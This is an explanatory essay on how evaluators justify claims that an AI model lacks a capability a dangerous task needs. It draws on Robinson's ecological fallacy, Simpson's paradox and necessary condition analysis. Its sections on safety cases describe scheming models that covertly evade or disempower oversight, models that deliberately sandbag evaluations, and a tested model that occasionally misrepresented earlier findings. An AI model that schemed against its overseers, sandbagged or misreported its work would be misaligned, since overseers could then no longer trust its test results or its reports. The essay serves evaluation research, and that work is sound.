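# Evidence across many models and within one model for claims about missing capability prerequisites

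## Claims that a model lacks something a dangerous task needs

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, designing a biological weapon or deceiving the people who oversee it. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, sometimes with outside evaluators, and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. Because they can hardly have the model carry out the harmful act, they give it proxy tasks, which are safer, smaller tasks that they hope use the same abilities. For example, the model might solve a hacking puzzle instead of attacking a power grid, or work on the shell of a harmless virus instead of a pathogen.

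Often the evaluators conclude that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. This is an inability claim: the claim that a particular model cannot carry out a given dangerous task. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, distinguish it from the claim that safeguards would stop the model. An inability claim has to hold with every safeguard switched off. Many such claims, written out in full, have the same three lines:

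- Task T needs capability C.
- Model M lacks C.
- So M cannot do T.

The argument is valid, but it is hard to establish whether its premises are true, and much of the evidence offered for them comes from models other than M. Weak models do badly at both C and T, strong models do better at both, and M falls somewhere in that range. Whether this pattern shows how C and T are related within M is a separate question, and it is harder to answer than it looks.

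### Two published versions of the argument

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft. Goemans and colleagues drafted one for the hacking risk from an AI model. They put the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk at the top and a set of risk models below it, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, the AI helps a technical non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice would. They derive proxy tasks from this risk model, here capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. Then they choose how to test the model on these tasks, for instance automatically or in trials that measure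 how much it helps people. The lowest claim, that the model did not beat the apprentice's score on a set of vulnerability-finding tasks, is narrow enough to check.

Failure on the puzzles implies weakness at finding real vulnerabilities only if the puzzles are representative. Goemans and colleagues make this a side-claim that the developer has to support with expert opinion or baseline experiments. They also begin with the easiest risk models, reasoning that an AI model that cannot enable basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This comes close to assuming that the hard tasks require the ability to do the easy ones. The list of risk models covers only conventional attacks. For novel attacks, which nobody can list beforehand, the template relies on monitoring after release.

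Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that all harmful behaviour from scheming models requires an ability they call scheming reasoning. They use "scheming" to mean covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Scheming reasoning is the ability to realise that a party with opposing goals oversees the model, and to see and act on the advantage of playing along for a while, evading or disempowering the oversight, or changing the other party's goals. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming had already treated a related capability, situational awareness, as a prerequisite. Situational awareness is roughly a model's knowledge that it is a model and of how its training works.

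More generally, Balesni and colleagues describe a capability evaluation as a graph. Evaluators draw the relevant capabilities as nodes, join them with arrows, write tasks that test the nodes, and combine the results into a probability that the model has the capability at the top. In practice, they add, most evaluators never draw the graph. An arrow can stand for a dependency or merely for an influence, and here the difference matters a great deal. If C only helps with T, a model without C may do T slowly, or badly, or in some other way, and the inability claim fails. (What exactly "needs" should mean takes more care than this.)

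They also describe a case in which the premise would fail. A model that could never have thought of planting vulnerabilities in critical software might still plant them if a malicious person did the scheming reasoning and then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on examples of the behaviour. So their argument also has to assume that a model without scheming reasoning will not cause the same harms by another route.

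### Elicitation

A failed test does not establish the premise that M lacks C, because it records only what the model did under one set of conditions. The prompt may have been poor, the tools missing or the attempts too few, or the model may have declined to try. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best possible performance through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning. For an inability claim, Balesni and colleagues require elicitation that brings performance close to the model's ceiling, or a sound way of extrapolating to that ceiling. They call the science of doing this nascent.

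Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, its public report on tests of the model, shows how far a score can move while the model stays the same. In one test the model received RNA sequences with measured scores, and had to predict the scores of further sequences and design new ones that would score highly. It had two hours of tool use in the basic condition, and in a second condition it had twenty-four hours, twice the text allowance, and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every metric in the second condition, so an evaluator who had run only the basic version would have underestimated what it could do.

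Refusals also lower scores. Because Mythos 5.1 tends to refuse weapons-related work, Anthropic gave its expert testers an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safeguards that cause refusals. This version still occasionally refused or underperformed, and Anthropic suspects that its scientific weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than the finished model's, so using it to avoid refusals may have lowered scores in another way.

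A model may also sandbag, meaning that it deliberately underperforms on a test. Balesni and colleagues suggest monitoring for sandbagging, preventing it (chiefly by fine-tuning the model on examples of optimal performance), or arguing that the model is incapable of it. The last argument is also an inability claim, and they rule it out when the test measures a capability that sandbagging requires.

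### The finding on Claude Opus 5.5

Developers still make inability claims about frontier models. Anthropic made one about biological and chemical weapons when it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treats it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and deploy weapons of a known kind. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally substitute for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon.

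The evidence in the card's summary is largely a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model across Anthropic's evaluations, and it did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in it. According to the earlier card, Mythos 5.1 reliably recombined published knowledge but rarely produced an approach that reviewers found novel. It accepted whatever framing the user supplied and missed how errors compound over a long programme of work. It occasionally misrepresented earlier findings, and it wrote laboratory plans that ignored stated constraints. The biologists who probed it rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and no expert tester rated it the equal of a world-leading specialist.

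The argument about Mythos 5.1 is that it cannot stand in for such a specialist because doing so requires original ideas, strategic judgement and reliable technical knowledge, and the model falls short in these. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's first benchmark on the RNA task, which was to beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants. It also passed the benchmark on a second task, predicting which altered virus shells would assemble. Anthropic describes both tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators. If that is right, failing either one despite good elicitation would have been enough to support an inability claim. Because the model passed both, the claim has to rest mostly on experts' judgement about what the model still gets wrong.

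The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) finds it far from obvious that a novel pathogen requires scarce expertise. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had narrowed the CB-2 definition from significant help for threat actors to substitution for scarce expertise. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objected that the new wording rests on the assumption that this expertise is necessary and is the only bottleneck that counts. An exercise in the Mythos 5.1 card gives his doubt some support. Five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop pathogen. The teams with plant specialists scored marginally higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the generalists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Five teams are very few and the task was defensive, but people without the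 specialist knowledge did nearly as well with a model's help.

Outside testing adds little evidence for or against the CB-2 claim. Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days, tested it on five tasks, and examined its likely effect on AI research and development. Its evaluators state that they did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

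### Where other models enter

Data from other models can enter an inability argument at three points, and it is easy to run them together.

An evaluator may use results from many models to support the premise that a dangerous task T needs a capability C. If no model with a low score on C has ever scored well on T, that looks like a sign that T needs C. For some dangerous tasks, this may be most of the available evidence, because few people have studied the internals of a single model to see how it does the task.

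Results from other models can also substitute for a missing test of C in M. Balesni and colleagues want a test for every capability in the graph, but they would also accept confidence that poor results on the existing tests strongly predict poor results on the missing ones. That confidence would probably have to come from models that have been given both sets of tests. Anthropic similarly says that it may omit its most laborious investigations, such as trials of how much a model helps people, for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment.

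The third use is to predict T from C, or from general ability, by comparison with models whose result on T is already known. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 does not cross its threshold for automated AI research, "being less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation". This inference is reasonable if Mythos 5 is below the threshold and the automated evaluations cover everything relevant. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic likewise cited research capabilities comparable to those of Mythos 5, but it also judged directly that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz, again as thezvi, summarises the reasoning and says he thinks it makes sense: Mythos did not pass, Opus 5 is about as capable, so Opus 5 does not pass. This argument does not depend on any particular missing capability.

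His review also gives a reason for caution, since models with nearly equal overall scores can differ clearly in a specific skill. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's index of general capability, slightly above the 161 of Claude Fable 5, the general-release counterpart of Mythos 5. But by his account Opus 5 cannot string together software exploits the way Mythos 5 can, in part because Anthropic deliberately avoided training it on such tasks. The newer model was weaker at this skill, but a newer model with a similar overall score could also be stronger.

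The Opus 5.5 finding is a mixed case because Anthropic tested the model itself but interpreted the results by comparing them with those of Mythos 5.1, whose weaknesses it had already judged disqualifying.

### Models, items and checkpoints

All of this evidence fits into one kind of table, where each entry is the score of one model, at one checkpoint, on one item. An item is one question or task in a test, and a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training. In the invented example below, evaluators test two models, early in training and at the end, on three practice programs that each contain a flaw. A component item tests a single step, which in this example is finding the flaw. The matching composite item requires that step together with others, which in this example means finding the flaw and exploiting it. A score of 1 means the model succeeded.

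| Model | Checkpoint | Find 1 | Find 2 | Find 3 | Exploit 1 | Exploit 2 | Exploit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | early | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | final | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | early | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | final | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers who compare models usually average each model's final results across items. For example, model A finds two of three flaws and exploits one, while model B finds all three and exploits two. Each model contributes one pair of numbers, and a between-model correlation is calculated from the pairs for many more than two models. Researchers who study only model A can compare items to see whether A exploits the same programs whose flaws it finds, or compare checkpoints to see whether it could find flaws before it could exploit them. They can also intervene by removing or supplying A's ability to find flaws and running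 the items again.

Every 0 depends on how hard the evaluators tried to elicit a 1. The rows are also not always independent, because many models share a lineage, which consists of a base model and all the models fine-tuned from it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and differ only in their safeguards. The results that Anthropic's experts got from an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 belong in a different row from those of the released model.

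Averaging also discards the link between paired items. If model A's single exploit had come on program 3, where it failed to find the flaw on its own, instead of on program 1, both of A's averages would be unchanged, and so would any correlation computed from them. A correlation across models therefore need not hold within any one of them. Inferring a within-model correlation from one across models is known in statistics as the ecological fallacy.

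## Why a correlation across groups need not hold inside any one of them

The standard demonstration of the ecological fallacy dates from 1950 and concerns literacy in the United States. Sociologists of the time often had rates for areas, such as crime rates or vote shares, but no matching data on individuals, so they correlated the rates across areas and drew conclusions about people. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, Robinson used the 1930 census, which had both kinds of data, to check whether correlations across areas could stand in for correlations across individuals.

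For each of the country's nine large census divisions, he had the percentage of residents aged ten or over who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate. The correlation between the two percentages was 0.946 across the nine divisions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect positive relation and 0 is none, and 0.773 across the 48 states. Across the 97 million individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203.

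Inside some divisions there was hardly any correlation. Robinson printed the full counts for New England, the Middle Atlantic, the East North Central states and the Pacific coast, and the correlation in each works out at less than 0.04. In New England, about 5 per cent of Black residents and 4 per cent of white residents were illiterate. The other five divisions, which include the South, give about 0.27 when pooled, so there was a relation in part of the country, but it was far weaker than 0.946.

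In Robinson's other comparison, the correlations for individuals and for groups had opposite signs. Across individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was 0.118. About 10 per cent of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3 per cent of the native-born. The correlation between the percentage foreign-born and the percentage illiterate was −0.619 across the nine divisions and −0.526 across the states. (Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong figures for the states, and corrected the state correlation to −0.46.) Immigrants were less literate than the native-born, but they tended to settle in states where the native-born were more literate than elsewhere.

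Discrepancies like these are possible because percentages, like a model's average scores, don't preserve the link between paired results. An area's percentages of Black and illiterate residents don't show how many residents are both, and the correlation over persons depends on that number. Many different correlations over persons are therefore compatible with the same correlation over areas. Robinson concluded that correlations over areas cannot validly replace correlations over persons.

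Robinson did not call the mistake a fallacy. *Individuals are not small groups, II* (Kurz, 2019) reports that the term "ecological fallacy" seems to have first appeared in a 1958 paper by the sociologist Hanan Selvin, and that the psychologist E. L. Thorndike had published the basic idea in 1939. *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (Gelman, 2011) cites the case as evidence that whatever a statistician does, somebody in psychometrics did it long before.

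### Faster typists and faster typing

A group can also be one person tested on many occasions, with the occasions as its members. The methodologist Ellen Hamaker gives an example from typing, which Kurz quotes. People who type fast probably make fewer errors than people who type slowly, because practised typists are both quicker and more accurate. But any one typist who tries to go faster will make more errors. The correlation between speed and errors is therefore negative across typists and positive within each one.

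Kurz simulated 50 such typists on 50 occasions each. He set the correlation between speed and errors at −0.8 for typists' long-run averages and at about 0.3 within each typist. On the first occasion alone, the correlation across the 50 typists was −0.70. A researcher who tested everyone once would have correctly concluded that faster typists are more accurate, but would have been wrong to expect a typist to make fewer errors by speeding up. *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (2024) uses the same example to illustrate the reverse mistake, in which someone makes people type faster, sees errors rise, and wrongly expects fast typists to be the careless ones.

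### Splitting one correlation into two parts

A short calculation connects these correlations. Take several models, each of which has answered many component items and the matching composite items. Write x for a model's score on one component item and y for its score on the composite item that goes with it. Let x̄_m be model m's own average component score, and x̄ the average over all pairs from all models. Then

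x − x̄ = (x̄_m − x̄) + (x − x̄_m)

The term (x̄_m − x̄) is the difference between the model's average and the overall average, and (x − x̄_m) is the difference between this one result and the model's average. The scores y split in the same way.

The covariance of x and y is the average of the product (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) over all pairs. Multiplying out the product gives four terms. Two of them multiply a model's distance by a single result's distance, and these average to zero, because the distances from a model's own average cancel within that model. This leaves

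total covariance = covariance between models + covariance within models

A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Dividing both sides by the standard deviations of all the x and all the y gives

r_total = η_X η_Y r_between + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_within

The symbols have these meanings:

- r_total is the correlation over all pairs from all models together.
- r_between is the correlation over models between their average component and composite scores, where each model counts in proportion to its number of pairs.
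- r_within is the correlation, over all pairs, between the distances of x and y from the model's own averages.
- η_X² is the share of the variance in component scores that lies between models, that is, the variance of the models' averages divided by the variance of all the scores. η_X is its square root, and η_Y² and η_Y are the same quantities for composite scores.
- 1 − η_X² and 1 − η_Y² are the shares that lie within models.

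Robinson published this identity in a rearranged form, and Hamaker's *cross sectional correlation* states it for people measured on many occasions. It holds for any data of this shape and puts no general restriction on how r_between and r_within relate. In Kurz's simulation, about 94 per cent of the variance lay between typists, so the positive relation within each typist had a weight of only about 6 per cent and almost disappeared from the total.

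Hamaker warns about two easily missed properties of the equation. One is that r_within pools everybody's deviations, so it can differ from the average of the individual correlations. In her example, the two variables have a correlation of 0.8 in half the people and 0.2 in the other half, so the average is 0.5. But the scores of the people with the weak correlation vary more and so count for more in the pooled figure, which makes r_within 0.32. A pooled figure for many models likewise need not describe the typical model, let alone the particular model that an inability claim is about.

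The two weights can also add up to less than one. If 10 per cent of the variance in X and 90 per cent of the variance in Y lie between persons, each weight is 0.3. With r_between at 0.5 and r_within at 0.32, the total correlation is then about 0.25, which is lower than either of them.

Robinson also used the identity to show that a correlation over areas equals the correlation over persons only if the average correlation within areas is at least as large as the correlation over persons. He thought real data almost never met this condition, because a relation is usually no stronger among people who are alike than in the whole population. Wakefield (2009), in *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs*, took the basic message of Robinson's paper to be that individual associations can be estimated from area data only in very rare situations.

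### Three models with a perfect correlation

This invented case is about as extreme as the problem can get. Three models each answer 100 component items and the 100 matching composite items. The weak model passes 20 of each kind, the middle model 50 and the strong model 80. The table gives the number of item pairs with each combination of results.

| Model | Passes both | Component only | Composite only | Passes neither |
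|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Middle | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Strong | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| All three | 93 | 57 | 57 | 93 |

The correlation over models is exactly 1, since the three pairs of pass rates lie on a straight line. Within each model it is 0. The weak model passes 4 of the 20 composite items whose component it passed, and 16 of the 80 whose component it failed, which is 20 per cent either way. For the strong model the figure is 80 per cent either way. (Test theory has a name for this pattern, local independence, and usually assumes it.)

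The correlation over all 300 pairs is 0.24, and the equation gives the same result. The variance of the three pass rates (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) is 0.06, and the variance of all 300 scores is 0.25, so η_X² and η_Y² are both 0.06/0.25 = 0.24. Hence r_total = 0.24 × 1 + 0.76 × 0 = 0.24.

The weak model's results on individual items don't support the explanation that it fails 80 composite items because it lacks the component skill. It solved 16 composite items despite failing the component when tested on it separately, and it did no better on composites whose component it had passed. An evaluator who had only the pass rates might still infer that explanation from the perfect correlation across models.

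The same pass rates would also fit complete dependence. If each model passed exactly the composite items whose component it passed, the correlation would be 1 within each model and still 1 across models. If the middle model instead passed exactly the 50 composites whose component it failed, the correlation within that model would be −1, but its pass rates would not change.

A correlation across models can also be absent even when success on the composite items depends completely on the component skill within each model. Suppose three other models pass 50, 70 and 90 component items and 40, 10 and 40 composite items, and that none of them ever passes a composite item without passing its component. The correlation between the two pass rates is exactly 0. The models differ on the composite items because of some other step, which the second model does badly. An evaluator who saw only the pass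 rates might wrongly conclude that the component skill did not matter.

On short tests, the relation within each model also affects the observed correlation between models' averages. Haslbeck and Epskamp show this for persons, by simulation and derivation, in *Observed correlations between person-means depend on within-person correlations*. If each model's averages are taken over n randomly drawn pairs, the covariance between those averages includes 1/n of the covariance within the model. That contribution is negligible here with 100 pairs, but it would not be with five. A between-model correlation from a handful of items therefore mixes the two levels to some degree, and the averages alone are not enough to separate them.

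### Simpson's paradox and causal diagrams

The three-model case contains both the ecological fallacy and Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines the paradox as an association in a population that emerges, disappears or reverses when the population is divided into parts. In Simpson's own example, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. Yet treated patients recover more often than untreated ones among both men (about 61 against 57 per cent) and women (about 44 against 40 per cent). The treatment looks useless overall because women, who recover less often than men, make up most of the treated group but a minority of the untreated one.

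Simpson's paradox involves comparing the correlation among individual results in the whole population with the correlation within its parts. In the three-model case, these are 0.24 and 0. The encyclopedia names this variety, where the whole shows an association but no subgroup does, after the statistician George Udny Yule. The ecological fallacy is an inference from the correlation between averages, which is 1 here. Kurz treats the fallacy as something of a special case of the paradox, with the person as the dividing variable, and the arithmetic is closely related. But an evaluator who has the item results can check for Simpson's paradox by splitting them up by model, while one who has only each model's averages has to guess at the relation within models.

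Splitting the data into groups does not show what causes what. The encyclopedia gives the example that people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake up with a headache. Among people who drank equally the evening before, the association vanishes, because drinking causes both. A causal diagram shows this with an arrow from drinking to each. Drinking is a confounder, a common cause that one has to hold fixed to see whether sleeping in one's clothes has any effect on headaches.

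Now suppose that a drug lowers the risk of heart disease only by producing a certain chemical in the blood, so the arrows run from drug to chemical to heart disease. Among people with equal levels of the chemical, those who take the drug will again have the same risk as those who don't, but this time holding the chemical fixed hides a real effect. The numbers can be identical in both cases, so deciding whether to hold the third variable fixed requires knowledge of the causes from outside the data.

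For test results, the diagram helps show which confounders a comparison within one model removes. A model's size, training data and general ability are the same for all of its items, and may well cause good scores on both component and composite items. Looking at one model at a time removes these confounders, but not causes that vary from item to item. For example, a long and obscure program may make it harder both to find a flaw and to exploit it. The two results will then correlate within a model even if exploiting the flaw does not require finding it separately. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes a belief in epidemiology that associations across individuals are intrinsically closer to the causal truth than associations across groups. The example of the obscure program is a reason not to extend that belief to models and their items.

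### When results across persons hold for one person

The psychologist Peter Molenaar asked when a result across people also holds for a single person. His answer uses ergodicity, a concept from physics and the theory of random processes. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one member for long enough gives the same statistics as looking at all members at one moment. In the form psychologists use, ergodicity requires homogeneity, meaning that everyone has the same means, variances and correlations, and stationarity, meaning that these do not change over time. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025) say in *Intra-individual versus inter-individual correlation* that if both hold, one can generalise from the population to the individual and back without danger of bias.

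The typists fail the homogeneity requirement because their average speeds differ, even though the relation between speed and errors is nearly the same for each typist. The three invented models fail it too. These conditions are strict, and any set of models that differ in overall ability violates them. The homogeneity requirement is still useful because it identifies what an evaluator would have to argue: either that the models are alike in the relevant respect, or that the evaluator has properly accounted for their differences.

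Little was known about how far correlations among cognitive abilities within one person differ from those across people until *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) reported results from the COGITO study. In that study, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 worked on nine tasks, three each for perceptual speed, episodic memory and working memory. They completed an average of 101 sessions, and the first 100 took about 197 days. The researchers adjusted how long the memory tasks displayed their material to suit each participant's level, so that scores would not bunch at the top or bottom. They used the daily scores to compute the correlations among the nine tasks for each person, then compared these with the correlations across people from tests taken before the daily sessions began.

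They measured distance with a symmetrical form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the amount of information lost when one distribution is used to describe data from another. The average distance between a person's own table and the table over persons was 5.90. If everyone's daily scores had followed the pattern over persons, chance would have produced a distance of about 0.85, and no participant's 95 per cent confidence interval included that value. For comparison, setting every correlation between tasks from different abilities to zero changes the table over persons by only 0.80, and merging the three abilities into one changes it by 11.36. The participants also differed from one another, by 6.84 on average.

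People who do well on one cognitive task tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a general factor, *g*. In the COGITO data, the matching tendency within a person, to do well on different tasks on the same days, was much weaker. An index of how evenly all nine tasks share in one common factor, with a maximum of 3, was 2.93 across people. Within a person it averaged 2.08, and it fell to 1.06 once the researchers had removed slow trends such as improvement with practice. They also predicted each person's score on one task from the same day's scores on the other eight. For almost all tasks, once the trends were removed, prediction rules from the between-person data did no better than guessing the person's own average. However, the working-memory factor coincided with the general factor both across people and in the average within-person table.

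Practice may have changed what some of the tasks measured. The table of correlations across persons from after the daily sessions was at a distance of 4.15 from the one from before them, which is not small compared with 5.90. Schmiedek and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the main result, because the within-person tables were even further from the later table (9.77 on average).

The COGITO results are strong evidence against inferring a person's own correlations from those of a population, but a weak correlation within a person is poor evidence that one ability does not need the other. Daily scores cover only the range that the person passes through. Suppose that a recall task needs a certain amount of working memory, and that a participant has more than enough of it every day. Her daily scores on the two may not correlate at all, although she could not do the recall task without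 working memory.

### Models as groups and as individuals

A model can be treated as a group of items or as an individual measured at several checkpoints. When it is treated as a group, models correspond to Robinson's states, items to residents, and pass rates to illiteracy rates. His arithmetic applies unchanged because it doesn't depend on the residents being people.

Evaluators can give every model the same items, whereas each state has its own residents, so evaluators can find out which items are hard for all models and allow for that. But they also have to decide which component item to pair with which composite item, a choice the census did not require because it recorded both properties for each resident. If the component item tests for a different kind of flaw from the one in the composite item, the correlation within a model may be low even if the model does depend on finding flaws.

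The typists and the COGITO participants correspond to models in the other sense, as individuals observed repeatedly, but this analogy is looser. A typist's speed varies around a fairly stable average, whereas training is meant to change the model, so its scores are not stationary. Two skills that both improve during training will correlate over checkpoints whether or not one depends on the other. Removing the trend, as Schmiedek and colleagues did, would also remove most of the evidence about when a model acquired each skill. Models do have one advantage over people in repeated testing, because an evaluator can reload a checkpoint and test it again unchanged, while the COGITO participants improved with practice.

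Shared lineages make a between-model correlation less informative than the number of models suggests, but models from one lineage may also do a task in similar ways, which would bring them closer to homogeneity. Evaluators would have to look inside several of them to find out. An inability claim usually concerns a single checkpoint, the one the developer is about to release. Within that checkpoint, only the items can vary unless evaluators intervene.

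## What makes a capability a prerequisite rather than a correlate

Task T requires capability C if, whenever a model succeeds at T, it has C. Equivalently, a model without C never succeeds at T. Evaluators use the second form to infer that a model can't do T because it lacks C. They can use the first to infer C from a success at T because, as *An extended version of Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA) allows more specific conclusions* points out, if X is necessary for Y, then Y is sufficient for X.

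A capability is a prerequisite for a task if the model has no way to do the task without it. This claim goes beyond any list of results, which only shows what has happened so far. Dul (2026), in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, adds that nothing else can make up for the missing condition. His example is a university that admits only applicants with a high-school diploma, so no amount of motivation will get an applicant in without one.

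If C is necessary for T, a plot with C on the horizontal axis and T on the vertical axis will have no cases in the upper-left corner, where T is high and C is low. The other three corners may hold any number of cases. A model may have C and still fail at T, which puts it in the lower-right corner, because it may lack something else that T requires.

### Complete dependence without correlation

Models can fail every composite item whose component they failed, even if their component and composite scores don't correlate. Suppose three models, P, Q and R, each answer 100 component items and the 100 matching composite items. They pass 50, 60 and 70 component items and 30, 40 and 30 composite items, respectively, and none passes a composite item whose component it failed. The correlation between the two scores across the three models is zero.

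| Model | Passes both | Component only | Composite only | Passes neither | Correlation within the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 0.65 |
| Q | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 0.67 |
| R | 30 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 0.43 |

The component pass rates differ from their average of 60 by −10, 0 and +10 points, and the composite rates differ from theirs by −3⅓, +6⅔ and −3⅓. The products of the paired differences add up to 33⅓ + 0 − 33⅓ = 0, so the correlation across models is exactly 0, as in the earlier example of complete dependence.

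Even inside P, Q and R the correlation falls well short of 1, because each model also passes components without passing the composites. When every composite success rests on a component success, the correlation within a model is

r = √[ p_T (1 − p_C) / ( p_C (1 − p_T) ) ]

where p_C and p_T are the pass rates on component and composite items. It reaches 1 only if the two rates are equal. A model that passes 95 components and 10 composites, all 10 of them among the 95, has a correlation of just 0.08 despite complete dependence. Another model might pass both items in 45 pairs, neither in 45, only the component in 5 and only the composite in 5. Its correlation is 0.8, yet it has solved five composite items without the step that they supposedly need.

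An empty corner is informative only if we would expect cases in it when the capability is not a prerequisite. If composite successes fell on items at random, the model with 95 and 10 passes would still have an empty corner 58 per cent of the time. For model P the chance is less than one in a billion. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *nca faqs* therefore require that, for a hypothesis to be testable, the condition can be absent and the outcome can occur. Hypotheses about dangerous tasks often fail this requirement. If no model has yet succeeded at T, the corner is empty for every capability, including those unrelated to T.

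An empty corner can also mislead, as a correlation can. In a plot of the pass rates of the weak, middle and strong models from the earlier example, no model has a low component score and a high composite score, yet the weak model solved 16 composite items whose component it had failed. An evaluator who infers from an empty corner across models that a particular model depends on C commits the ecological fallacy, as does one who infers it from a correlation.

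### Necessary condition analysis

Jan Dul, a management researcher at Erasmus University Rotterdam, developed necessary condition analysis (NCA), a statistical method based on the empty corner. Since he published his main paper on it in 2016, researchers have used it in hundreds of articles, mostly on businesses and people.

For graded scores, the method draws a ceiling line through the best outcomes at each level of the condition. *Predicting the Significance of Necessity* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2019) gives an example in which both scores run from 1 to 9. Cases with a condition score of 1 reach at most 3 on the outcome, those with 2 reach at most 4, and so on up to a condition score of 7, where the highest outcome becomes possible. An outcome of 6 therefore requires a condition score of at least 4. The empty area above the line is 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 units out of 64, which gives an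 effect size of 0.33, large by the method's conventions.

Dul also asks for a theory of why the outcome needs the condition, and for a significance test. The test shuffles the outcome scores among the cases many times and counts how often the corner is at least as empty as in the real data.

*Necessity as a Function of Skewness* (Sorjonen, Wikström Alex and Melin, 2017) criticizes the method by showing that two unrelated variables produce a large empty corner if few cases score low on the condition and few score high on the outcome. The paper applies this to a study of 1,594 people that reported an effect size of 0.25 for intelligence as a necessary condition of creative achievement. Most people in such studies have few creative achievements. With an outcome that skewed and a symmetric intelligence score, the paper's formula gives an expected effect of 0.33 for unrelated variables. An easy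 component test and a hard composite test would also produce few low scores on the condition and few high scores on the outcome.

ERIM's *Publications about misinterpretations and critique on NCA*, a list of replies from the research institute at Dul's university, accepts the point but answers that the significance test detects such cases. That is a fair answer for unrelated variables, but Sorjonen and Melin found that the test also gives positive results when the condition helps to produce the outcome without being necessary for it, and more often the more it helps. The method's defenders reply that the test can only reject the hypothesis that the variables are unrelated, and that the case for necessity also depends on theory and a minimum effect size.

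The reply is correct about significance tests, but the test is of little use with data on AI models. Scores on almost any two capabilities rise together as models become stronger, so nobody seriously thinks they are unrelated. The plausible alternative to necessity is that the two are correlated through general ability, which can also leave the corner empty. *Adding some rigor to Necessary Condition Analysis* estimates how large an effect to expect from the correlation alone. Of the 25 published effects it re-examines, 20 were no larger than that. The size of the correlation doesn't separate the two explanations either. In the simulations in *Chapter 6 NCA's statistics*, the correlation was 0.38 in data with a true ceiling and 0.34 in data where the condition only raised the outcome on average.

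The effect size also depends on measurement. Feraco (2026), in *The Bare Necessities of NCA*, simulated psychological scores with a fixed underlying relation and varied only the measurement. Going from four to seven response categories raised the average effect from 0.080 to 0.165. In another simulation, increasing the sample from 250 to 10,000 lowered it from 0.201 to 0.172, because larger samples include a few cases in regions that small samples leave empty. Feraco is writing about questionnaires, but the units of a benchmark's pass rate also depend on which items its makers chose.

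Dul holds that data cannot settle which causal account is right, and that a necessity claim needs an explanation of why nothing can compensate for the condition's absence. He also accepts a necessity claim despite a few rare exceptions, which he treats as special cases worth studying. That may be reasonable for firms, but it is a serious weakness for an inability claim, because the model under evaluation may be the exception.

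### Models in which skills compensate

The explanation that Dul asks for comes down to how capabilities combine. In a compensatory model, strength in one makes up for weakness in another. A standard form from test theory gives the probability of success as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b))

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the levels of two skills, a₁ and a₂ their weights, and b the difficulty of the item. Only the weighted sum matters, so a large enough θ₂ can offset any shortfall in θ₁. In a conjunctive model, success requires every skill, and the probabilities multiply: P = p₁ × p₂. If a model finds the flaw in 10 per cent of programs and every exploit requires finding it, the model cannot exploit more than 10 per cent, however well it writes exploits.

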